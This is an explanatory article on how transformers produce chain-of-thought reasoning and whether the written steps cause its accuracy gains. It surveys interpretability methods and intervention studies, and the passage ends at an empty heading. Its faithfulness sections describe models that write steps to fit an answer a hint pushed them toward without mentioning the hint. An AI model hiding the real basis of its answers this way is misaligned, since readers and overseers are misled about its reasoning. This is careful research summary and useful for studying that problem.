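# How transformers carry out step-by-step reasoning, and whether the written steps cause the gains from chain of thought

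## How a transformer writes a chain of thought, and how its insides are examined

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To answer a question, it produces one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that many models answer more questions correctly if they first write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought. A direct answer has no reasoning text before it. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two methods, for the same model and the same questions. The gain is well established for at least some kinds of question. Its cause is much less clear, and understanding the proposed explanations requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

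### From text to a prediction

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model. The transformer then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

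Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. For example, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head scores the current position and every earlier one for relevance, then copies in a weighted mix of what it finds there. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and sees no other. Researchers often treat the MLP blocks as the place where a model stores facts. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leaving out some rescaling, layer *l* updates the state *x* at position *i* like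 this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{h}$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here *a* is the weight that head *h* gives to position *j*, and the matrix *W* converts what the head reads into what it adds. The condition *j* ≤ *i* means that a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole input, and the model takes its next token from there. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the top state at that position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

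### What passes from one forward pass to the next

Each forward pass produces one new token. The software appends it to the input and runs the model again, so a 300-token chain of thought takes about 300 forward passes.

Adding a token does not change the states at earlier positions, because those positions cannot read the new one, so the software does not need to recompute them. It stores two vectors for every layer and position, a key and a value, in the KV cache. A head compares the key with the current position to set the weight *a*, and copies material from the value.

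Two things carry over from one forward pass to the next. One is the generated token, which enters the bottom layer as input. The other is the set of keys and values cached during the earlier pass, which each layer can read through attention.

The two routes reach different layers. In the equations above, a state at layer *l* draws only on states from the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones. If a result first appears at layer 25, later positions can read it from the cache at layer 26 and above, but layer 5 has no access to it. Only the token carries information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. A computation with more successive steps than the layers allow therefore has to pass through written tokens somewhere, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for reading models' reasoning on this fact.

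The token route also carries little information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the cache holds thousands of numbers per position.

In the opening example of *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model answers directly, it gives 27, which is wrong. With a chain of thought, it writes that 23 - 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Once the model has written the token "3", that token enters the next forward pass at the lowest layer, and every layer above can use it to work out 3 + 6. A given model might not rely on the written token, though, because the cached states at other positions may already hold the 3, or even the 9.

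The model's weights and the tokens of the text together determine everything in the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes how the system uses this when hardware fails partway through a response. It rebuilds the cache by rerunning the model over the saved tokens. But the cache also holds results of computation that a reader of the text cannot see, such as a partial sum stored at a position where the visible token may be just "so".

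### How large the gain is, and where it falls

Wei and colleagues put eight examples with written-out reasoning before each question and compared this with a prompt whose examples gave only answers. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM rose from 17.9% with the answer-only examples to 56.9% with the written-out reasoning.

The gain varied widely even within arithmetic. On problems that take a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without chain of thought. PaLM had little room to improve on these problems, but LaMDA, an older Google model, had plenty and showed the same pattern. With chain of thought, its accuracy rose from 73.2% to 76.2% on one-operation problems and from 7.6% to 44.9% on a multi-step set.

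In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) conducted the widest survey of which tasks benefit from chain of thought. They collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without it from 110 papers, and found average gains of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (sorting words, tracking the state of a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where either the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

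Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Chain of thought helped mostly with carrying out the plan, but a symbolic solver given the model's plan did that part better still. Chain of thought also lowers accuracy on some tasks. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, cites experiments with puzzles from psychology on which deliberation makes people do worse. Models also did worse on these puzzles when they used a chain of thought.

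All of this concerns models that reason because a prompt tells them to. More recent reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has modes with different amounts of reasoning, which allows a comparison within one model. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

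| Benchmark | Non-Think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam questions) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

The gap is enormous in competition mathematics and about four points on MMLU-Pro, which fits the older picture. The last row fits less well, because short factual questions require little calculation, yet the longest reasoning adds almost 13 points. We therefore shouldn't assume that trained models gain only on the kinds of tasks where prompted models did.

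These are imprecise measurements of the gain defined above. In Non-Think mode, the mathematics prompt still includes an instruction to reason step by step, and the model has a window of about 8,000 tokens to do so, so a true direct answer would probably score lower than 31.7%. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for the modes, with different length penalties, and then distilled the specialists into one model (trained the final model to match their output probabilities). Some of the 62-point gap between Non-Think and High may come from that training and not from the extra text.

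### Prompted chains and trained chains

The two kinds of chain are shaped by different training pressures, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. A prompted model produces its chain the same way it produces any other output. It learned from human text, and then usually from human ratings, so its chain tends to resemble a helpful explanation. Such a chain could raise accuracy or only appear to.

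Korbak and colleagues point out that the reward used to train a reasoning model typically depends on the final answer, not on the chain itself. Training therefore shapes the chain indirectly, much as it shapes the model's internal states, by favouring chains that tend to precede correct answers. This gives some reason to expect that trained chains contribute more to the answer, but a chain can precede correct answers for reasons that have little to do with its content. Some training also acts on the chain directly, for example through a length penalty like DeepSeek's.

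For both kinds, moving from a direct answer to a chain of thought changes several things at once. The model can read the content of the steps, it gets many more forward passes before it must answer, and the prompt or training that produced the chain may have changed how it treats the question. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation, which the usual comparison, including theirs, doesn't do. We can't tell from accuracy alone which of these changes explains the gains, which is why so much of the evidence comes from inside the model.

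### Tools for looking inside

Researchers use some tools only to read a model's internal states, and others to change a state and see how the output changes. The difference matters because a model can contain information that it never uses.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to recover information from a model's internal states. For example, they might run a model over thousands of sums like 23 - 20, record the residual stream at the equals sign in layer 12, and train a probe to output the difference. If the probe succeeds on sums outside its training set, the difference is present in that state in a form the probe can extract. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe is no evidence that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned to subtract two numbers recorded in the state, rather than to read their difference from it. Researchers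 guard against this by training a second probe on randomised labels, to see how much a probe of that size can learn on its own.

The **logit lens** applies the unembedding, normally used only on the top layer, to an intermediate state, as if the model skipped its remaining layers. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third among possible tokens. The logit lens needs no training, which is an advantage over probes. However, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high in a middle layer, and information that matters to the answer may never appear as a high-ranking token. The plain version also gives implausible readings on some models, so researchers have built corrected ones. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two of them: the tuned lens, which learns an adjustment for each layer, and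 the J-lens, which estimates how a change at a given layer affects the top layer on average.

In **activation patching**, researchers take an internal state from one run and put it into another. Lincroft and colleagues run a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which leads to "Paris", and a matching prompt about the Colosseum, which leads to "Rome". They then rerun the Colosseum prompt, replacing one state with the layer-20 state at "Tower" that the lens had read, and the model predicts "Paris". The lens reading had shown only that the state contained something about Paris. The patch shows that this state is enough to change the answer in that context, though it does not rule out other ways for the model to produce "Paris". An unchanged answer would have suggested that the relevant information was elsewhere.

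**Ablation** means disabling a component and checking what the model can no longer do. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 7B on puzzles about invented creatures: Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses, so Max is a tumpus. If the model stops drawing that conclusion when a certain attention head is disabled, the head was contributing to it. Dutta and colleagues first replaced outputs with zeros, but this severely disrupted the model's computation, so they substituted average values from other inputs. A negative result is hard to interpret because other components often take over the missing function, so a head that seems dispensable when removed may still matter in normal operation.

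**Sparse autoencoder features.** Single numbers in the residual stream rarely mean anything on their own, and one explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It is trained to approximate each residual stream state as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary, under a penalty that keeps most items at zero. These items are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning. For example, a feature might be active on text about Texas and almost nowhere else. If it were active on a question that never names Texas, that would suggest the model was representing Texas internally, and researchers could switch the feature off to see whether the answer changed. Because the reconstruction is only approximate, an explanation based on features can leave out something the model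 relies on. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which the part of the state that the dictionary failed to reconstruct altered the model's predictions far more than random noise would.

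## What it means for the answer to depend on the written steps

Suppose we ask a model for c, given that a = 3, b = a + 4, and c = 2b. It writes "b = 7, c = 14" and answers 14. The steps and the answer are correct, but we can't tell from this whether the model used the written 7 to get 14. It may have computed 14 from the question inside its layers, without using the steps it wrote.

To tell the two cases apart, we change the 7 to an 8, delete everything after it, and make the model answer at once. The answer becomes 16 if the model uses the written steps and stays 14 if it bypasses them. An answer depends causally on a written step if changing only that step changes the answer. A non-causal shortcut is a way of getting from the question to the answer without using the content of the steps.

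### Four causal structures

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used edits like this to classify models. It divides a response into an instruction (Z), a chain (X) and an answer (Y). The instruction includes the wording of the task, any worked examples and any hint about the answer, but not the facts of the question, which stay the same throughout. In our example, the three equations are fixed, but an experimenter can add the hint "I think the answer is 20".

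There are four structures, which differ in what influences the answer. The last two columns show how a model with each structure would respond in the example.

| Structure | Causal arrows | Hint of 20 added, chain unchanged | b edited to 8, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (type I) | Z → X → Y | 14 | 16 |
| Common cause (type II) | Z → X and Z → Y | 20 | 14 |
| Full connection (type III) | Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y | Sometimes 20 | Sometimes 16 |
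| Isolation (type IV) | None into Y | 14 | 14 |

Bao and colleagues describe type I as reasoning and type II as explaining, because a type II model writes a chain to fit an answer it already favours. Type III mixes the two.

A model counts as isolated even if it computes 14 in its layers from the equations and ignores both the hint and the chain, because the question never varies and so has no arrow of its own. Types II and IV are therefore both compatible with a shortcut. Type I doesn't completely exclude one either, since the question could still influence the answer directly, alongside the chain.

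### How the tests work, and what they found

To test for an arrow, Bao and colleagues estimate an average treatment effect (ATE):

$$\text{ATE}_{X \to Y} = E(Y \mid Z, do(X)) - E(Y \mid Z)$$

$$\text{ATE}_{Z \to Y} = E(Y \mid X, do(Z)) - E(Y \mid X)$$

The notation *do*(X) means the experimenters set the chain themselves instead of letting the model write it. They score each answer as right or wrong, so they measure the effect as a change in accuracy. They draw an arrow if the change is statistically significant at the 1% level.

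They changed the chain in two ways. The helpful change supplied a correct "golden" chain, which they had for four of their six tasks. The harmful one replaced numbers at random in mathematics problems, or negated the last third of the statements in logic problems. They changed the instruction either by having GPT-4 reword it (asking the model to solve the problem as a chef or a detective, for instance) or by adding a hint that pointed to a wrong answer.

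GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave clear examples of three structures:

- On GSM8K word problems, its accuracy was 74.2% with its own chains, 100% with golden chains and 1.8% with random numbers. Hints made almost no difference, so this is a causal chain.
- On addition, golden chains and random numbers each moved accuracy by less than two points, but a wrong hint cut it from 78.2% to 22.8%. This is common cause.
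- On multiplication, random numbers cut accuracy from 45.4% to zero. With golden chains in place, a wrong hint still cost about 15 points, which makes this full connection.

They ran the same tests on GPT-4 and two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA are logic benchmarks.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | II | III | II | II |
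| Multiplication | IV | III | III | I |
| GSM8K | III | III | I | I |
| ProofWriter | III | III | III | III |
| FOLIO | II | IV | I | IV |
| LogiQA | II | IV | III | IV |

Full connection was the most common structure, appearing in 10 of the 24 cases. Only four cases were causal chains, although the written steps had a significant effect on the answer in 14 cases (types I and III together).

Some of these labels are less informative than they look. Llama 2 7B solved only 0.2% of the multiplication problems, so a harmful edit could barely lower its accuracy, and "isolation" may just mean that the model can't multiply. The labels also depend on sample size. Negating statements lowered GPT-4's accuracy on FOLIO by 4.9 points, which was not significant with 204 questions, while a drop of 4.0 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo on LogiQA was significant with 600. In logic problems, the edits mostly test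 the end of the chain, because Bao and colleagues found that negating statements at the beginning or in the middle had little effect and dropped those versions.

### The extension to reasoning models

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the tests to models trained to reason. Before answering, these models write a long exploratory "thinking" section and then a shorter explanation. Fu and colleagues edited each text while keeping the other fixed. The figures below are percentages of correct answers for GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

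| Task | GPT-4, intact | GPT-4, chain edited | R1, intact | R1, thinking edited | R1, explanation edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 27.8 |
| Multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 65.2 |
| ProofWriter | 70.8 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 79.3 |
| FOLIO | 68.6 | 63.7 | 79.9 | 78.4 | 63.7 |
| LogiQA | 68.8 | 68.3 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 74.0 |

Editing R1's explanation had a significant effect on all of these tasks and on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, but editing its thinking had no significant effect on any of them. Wrong hints mattered only on addition, where they lowered the score by 1.8 points, so R1 counts as a causal chain on five tasks and as full connection on one. GPT-4 counts as a causal chain on two of its six tasks.

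R1's thinking may well have influenced the answer by producing the correct explanation. If the thinking contains "b = 7, c = 14" and the explanation repeats it, the model can still read the correct steps in the explanation after the 7 in the thinking is changed. Because the experiment leaves the explanation intact, it measures only the effect of the thinking that doesn't pass through the explanation.

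Across ten models, Fu and colleagues classified 63% of the cases for reasoning models as causal chains, compared with 30% for the other models. R1 and QwQ-32B, which were both trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reached 83%. Three models that had only learned to imitate R1's output reached 50%, the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

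These models differ in many ways besides training. Fu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by applying reinforcement learning to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The number of causal chains rose from one to four out of six, mainly because hints lost their influence. However, the average effect of editing the chain fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7% of the largest possible effect. Training made this model's answers harder to mislead, but we have no sign that it made them depend more on the written steps.

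### Using the chain and needing it

Editing a chain tests whether the model uses it, but we have to remove the chain to find out whether the model needs it. For example, a model might switch its answer to 16 when it reads "b = 8", even if it could have answered 14 without a chain.

GPT-4 seems to rely on the written steps in multiplication even when it can find the product without them. Bao and colleagues measured its accuracy at 48.8% when it answered directly and 4.0% after random edits to the chain of thought. If both experiments used the same problems, GPT-4 answered at least 44.8% of them correctly without a chain but incorrectly with a corrupted one.

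On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy was 49.6% with direct answers and 94.6% with a chain, so it apparently needed the chain for many problems. Yet replacing the numbers in the chain lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. We can't tell from this edit why the drop was so small. GPT-4 may have recognised the bad numbers and recalculated from the question, relied on the operations described in the chain rather than the digits, or benefited from the extra tokens regardless of their content.

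This case also shows how much the labels depend on the choice of intervention. Bao and colleagues called GPT-4 on GSM8K a causal chain because golden chains improved its accuracy by 5.2 points. Fu and colleagues counted only harmful interventions, so they labelled the same model on the same task "isolation", which they interpret to mean that it memorised the answers. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with a 45-point gain.

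Redundancy can also hide a step's effect on the answer. Suppose the chain in our example is "b = 7. Check: 3 + 4 = 7, so b = 7." If an experimenter changes one 7, the model can still read another, so the experimenter might conclude that neither matters. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to the numbers in them. A step that seems to have no effect in the first test may have one in the second.

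Some evidence from inside models suggests that the same information can reach the answer with or without a written chain. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that intervening on internal features shared between reasoning and prediction had similar effects on the answer with and without a chain. So showing that a feature affects the answer when a chain is present doesn't show that the feature needs the chain to have that effect.

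### Splitting the gain between content and length

To separate the effect of a chain's content from that of the extra forward passes, we can compare a full chain with filler tokens, such as dots, of the same length. Take an invented model with an accuracy of 0.30 with no chain, 0.40 with filler of equal length, and 0.90 with a full chain:

$$\underbrace{0.90 - 0.30}_{\text{gain: } 0.60} = \underbrace{(0.40 - 0.30)}_{\text{extra tokens: } 0.10} + \underbrace{(0.90 - 0.40)}_{\text{content: } 0.50}$$

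One sixth of the gain comes from the extra tokens and five sixths from what they contain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which filler, either dots or learned "pause" tokens, also improved real models' results on some tasks.

The split is a useful first estimate, but the remaining 0.50 attributed to "content" includes the effects of correct intermediate values, relevant words, the format of a worked solution and possibly a plainly stated answer. Testing a chain of the same length and format with wrong values would separate some of these. The 0.10 may also underestimate what extra computation could contribute, because a model that has never seen long rows of dots may use them badly.

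Writing a chain can affect a model's accuracy even when the digits in the chain have little effect. On six-digit addition, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 96.2% with direct answers and 67.4% with a chain, although putting random digits in the chain barely changed its accuracy. Either answering in steps or the prompt that asked for steps did harm there. If deleting a chain changes the answer, that doesn't show that the model was using the chain's content, because deletion removes both the content and the length.

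### Copying an answer and deriving it

In the original example, the chain ends with "c = 14", so the model can answer by copying the last number. If we change b to 8 but leave "c = 14" in place, a model that copies will answer 14, as will a model that ignores the chain. If we leave b = 7 and change the last step to "c = 20", the model that copies will answer 20. Its answer depends causally on the result stated in the chain, but not on the step that led to it. The first edit had to remove everything after b so that the model couldn't copy the result.

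The same concern applies to the golden chains. A worked GSM8K solution normally ends by calculating the answer, so GPT-3.5-Turbo could have reached 100% by copying. The result shows that the chain can determine the answer, but not that the model follows the reasoning. Even if a model copies its answer from the last step, an earlier step such as "b = 7" contributed to the gain if the model needed it to write "c = 14".

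### Causal dependence and faithfulness

Faithfulness concerns how well the written reasoning describes the computation behind the answer. Barez and colleagues give four criteria for it:

- **Causal relevance.** Changing a step should affect the conclusion. If the model answers 14 whether b is 7 or 8, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion should rest on the stated reasoning. A model that picks 20 because of a hint, and then invents steps that lead to 20, fails this criterion.
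- **Completeness.** The chain should disclose all the critical causes of the answer. It doesn't have to describe every internal operation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning should meet the relevant standards of correctness, such as the rules of logic.

The edit to b tests what Barez and colleagues call causal relevance, though the more common term, and the one used above, is "causal dependence". They count soundness as one of four jointly necessary conditions, but they also say it is not a strict requirement, because an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning would be unsound.

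An answer can depend on a chain that is unfaithful. For example, a prompt may contain a hint that a professor favours 20, and the model may write "b = 10, c = 20" without mentioning the professor. Changing those numbers may well change the answer, even though the chain omits the reason for them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, studied cases like this with three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the chain did not mention it at least 80% of the time. When they replaced those chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. They also used causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct effect from its effect through the chain, and found that unmentioned hints can act partly through the chain.

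Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. To support this, they sampled many chains for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 chains, but extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata. The professor result shows that the model can sometimes report the hint, but any chain that left it out is still incomplete. Much of the disagreement with Barez and colleagues is about definitions, because Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness.

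A model could also compute b = 7 and then c = 14 internally, write down exactly those steps, and ignore the text when it answers. The steps would describe the computation accurately but have no effect on the answer. To explain the gain, we need to know whether the text contributed, which it can do without describing the computation completely. Barez and colleagues likewise treat a "causal" chain, whose steps measurably affect the answer, as a looser standard than a faithful one. Their argument against treating chains as explanations still allows chains to cause the gain, since they accept that written steps may be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks.

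### The non-causal argument

The argument that the written steps do not cause the gain has three premises:

1. Wrong or empty text helps as much as good text.
2. The answer is fixed inside the model before it writes the text.
3. Changing the text leaves the answer alone.

Therefore, the written steps do not produce the gain.

The first premise requires wrong or empty text to help substantially. In the invented example, filler would have to raise accuracy to about 0.90, not 0.40. The wrong text also has to be what the model reads just before it answers. If the prompt contains examples with faulty reasoning but the model then writes "b = 7, c = 14" correctly, correct steps were still available when it answered.

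If the correct answer is already fixed before the chain, as in the second premise, it is unclear why the model gets so many questions wrong when it has to answer directly. One reply is that the model has the answer internally but can't yet express it. To support this, researchers would need to find the correct answer in the model's states before the chain begins, on questions that the model fails when answering directly. Finding it halfway through the chain would not be enough, since the first half might have produced it. Researchers would also have to change that internal answer and see the final answer change with it, because a successful probe alone doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

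Testing the third premise requires editing values needed for the answer, with no intact copy elsewhere in the chain and no final answer left to copy. The test must also rule out the possibility that the model corrects the edit. A model that detects the error in "b = 8" and recalculates will still answer 14, even though it has read the text and may have needed the extra tokens for its computation.

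Researchers can also run a version of this test on internal states. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the states at the chain's positions with states from a run without a chain, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They compared this drop with the drop from patching random positions outside the chain. Leaving out safeguards for very small drops, their index at layer *l* is:

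$$\text{CMI}_l = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{chain},l} - \Delta_{\text{control},l})}{\Delta_{\text{chain},l} + \Delta_{\text{control},l}}$$

On yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA benchmark, the average over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger Phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score need not mean that the model bypassed the chain, so these figures support the third premise less strongly than they appear to. If attention has already copied the 7 to a later position by layer 10, replacing the state at "7" in layer 25 will do nothing. A model that reads its chain in only a few layers will therefore have a low average.

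All three premises also have to hold for the same model and the same questions, the ones that make up the gain. In the invented example, the model answers 30% of questions correctly without a chain. Its answers to those questions may well be fixed in advance and stay the same however the text is edited, but those questions contribute nothing to the rise from 30% to 90%. Even if the premises held for the remaining questions, they would rule out only the content of the steps as the cause of the gain, and the extra forward passes could still be responsible.

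## Prompts with wrong or late reasoning that still raise accuracy

The first premise of the non-causal argument is that wrong or empty text helps as much as good text. It goes back to prompt experiments in 2022 and 2023, most of which put a few worked examples, or demonstrations, before the question. One explanation, which we can call the prompt explanation, is that demonstrations raise accuracy by showing the model the topic and the expected format, and that the reasoning the model then writes is incidental.

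### Reasoning placed after the answer

If the prompt explanation is right, the order of the reasoning and the answer in a demonstration shouldn't matter much. Wei and colleagues tested this by putting the reasoning after the answer, so the model saw the same worked solutions but had to answer before writing any steps. They also tried putting only an equation before the answer, or a row of dots with as many characters as the equation. The figures are percentages of correct answers for the largest LaMDA model. SVAMP and MAWPS contain easier word problems than GSM8K. The task in Sports is to decide whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and the task in Coin flip is to decide whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it.

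| Demonstrations | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Sports | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 99.6 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 50.2 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 50.7 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | – | – |

Putting the reasoning after the answer was hardly better than leaving it out. On coin-flip problems, the model was almost perfect when it wrote the steps first and did no better than guessing otherwise. Replacing the steps with dots worked no better, although later experiments with filler tokens had more mixed results.

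On SVAMP, demonstrations with only equations kept 5.6 of the 7.2 points gained from full reasoning, but on GSM8K they kept none of the gain. Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one step. In one of their examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second 20. With equation-only demonstrations, the model wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. With full reasoning, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second half, then added 4 to get 9. So how much the text before the answer helped depended on its content, which is hard to explain if the text only sets a format.

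Yet late explanations help in some settings. In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) added explanations after the answers in demonstrations for 40 difficult tasks. Large models then answered new questions more accurately, without writing an explanation first. The explanations also helped more than matched control text, so the gain did not come from format alone.

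These two results are compatible because Lampinen and colleagues found an improvement in direct answers, which is separate from the gain from chain of thought. An explanation can clarify what an unfamiliar task requires, which may be why explanations helped on their tasks. Arithmetic examples leave less to clarify. Their result shows that a prompt can raise accuracy even when the model writes no chain, so a comparison that changes both the prompt and the chain may overstate the chain's effect.

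### Demonstrations with invalid logic

The best-known evidence for the prompt explanation comes from demonstrations whose reasoning is wrong. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning by hand so that it no longer logically supported the answer. One of their questions says that Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35 between them. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get the same answer, 39.

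An InstructGPT model from OpenAI solved 15.4% of 800 GSM8K problems when the demonstrations in its prompt gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid reasoning and 39.5% when the reasoning was invalid. On Bamboogle, a set of factual questions that need more than one step, its scores in the same three conditions were 20.6, 45.2 and 39.4.

Wang and colleagues report that invalid reasoning retains 80–90% of the performance of chain of thought. That figure compares total scores, so a model that gained nothing from its demonstrations would still retain 32% on GSM8K. Invalid reasoning still kept most of the gain, 24.1 of 33.1 points (73%), but valid reasoning added another nine points.

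Critics objected that such results came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because language models did badly on them. They wrote three invalid demonstrations per task, again with correct final answers. In one, "not not True" is simplified to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, had the highest average accuracy with valid reasoning, slightly lower accuracy with invalid reasoning, and the lowest with answer-only demonstrations.

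While writing the invalid versions, they found that the published "valid" demonstrations for at least three tasks already contained errors. One gave the product of -61 and -3 as 123 instead of 183. An earlier line had -41 rather than -61, and -41 times -3 is 123, so 123 was still the right answer to the original problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main source of the gain. That seems right for one model on these tasks. They also suggested that the gains may not come from logical reasoning at all, which is a much larger claim. They scored only the final answers, so they didn't test whether the reasoning Codex wrote was valid.

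### What the model writes after a bad demonstration

The experimenters wrote the wrong reasoning in these prompts, but the model still wrote its own chain for each new question. Wang and colleagues read the chains the model wrote after invalid demonstrations and found them indistinguishable overall from those it wrote after valid ones. When the final answer was correct, the model had almost always reached it through sound steps, so it had copied the layout of the demonstrations but not their logic.

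Wang and colleagues also counted how many of the reference solution's intermediate numbers appeared in the model's own chain, excluding numbers given in the question. For Leah's chocolates, the chain would have to contain 74. They did this for several kinds of damaged demonstration, including some with the steps out of order and some about a different subject (Patricia's hair instead of Leah's chocolates, with different numbers). The figures below are percentages for GSM8K.

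| Demonstrations | Intermediate numbers found in the model's chain | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 43.9 | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.8 | 39.5 |
| Steps out of order | 25.2 | 23.1 |
| Irrelevant reasoning | 9.6 | 11.0 |

When the model's own chain of thought got worse, its accuracy fell too. Invalid logic in the demonstrations did little harm to either, but irrelevant demonstrations badly damaged both. In a sample of 20 questions, the model wrote irrelevant reasoning for 15, and its overall accuracy was lower than with no reasoning. The prompt explanation is right that relevance matters, but it seems to matter largely because it keeps the model's own reasoning on the question.

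We would expect this pattern if the model used its chain, but it doesn't prove that the model did. A confusing prompt could damage the chain and the answer separately. Unlike the invalid demonstrations, the irrelevant ones also ended in wrong answers, so the two sets differed in more than their reasoning.

Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, addressed this by intervening on the chain. Causal abstraction checks whether a system responds to changes in the same way as a simple causal model of it, which here is the arithmetic in the chain. If the language model follows that arithmetic, changing b to 8 in the earlier example should give exactly 16. Any other new answer would show that the text had some influence, but not that the language model was following the stated calculation.

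Tan found that when models wrote correct chains, their answers largely, though not completely, followed the stated calculations. Models that followed them more closely tended to be more accurate, and correct answers usually came with correct chains. Tan thought other internal processes might also be involved in some models. The study covers only arithmetic word problems, but it tests the chain the model reads just before answering, which experiments with bad demonstrations do not. Its results are hard to reconcile with the view that the chain is incidental, at least for this kind of problem.

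### Answer templates

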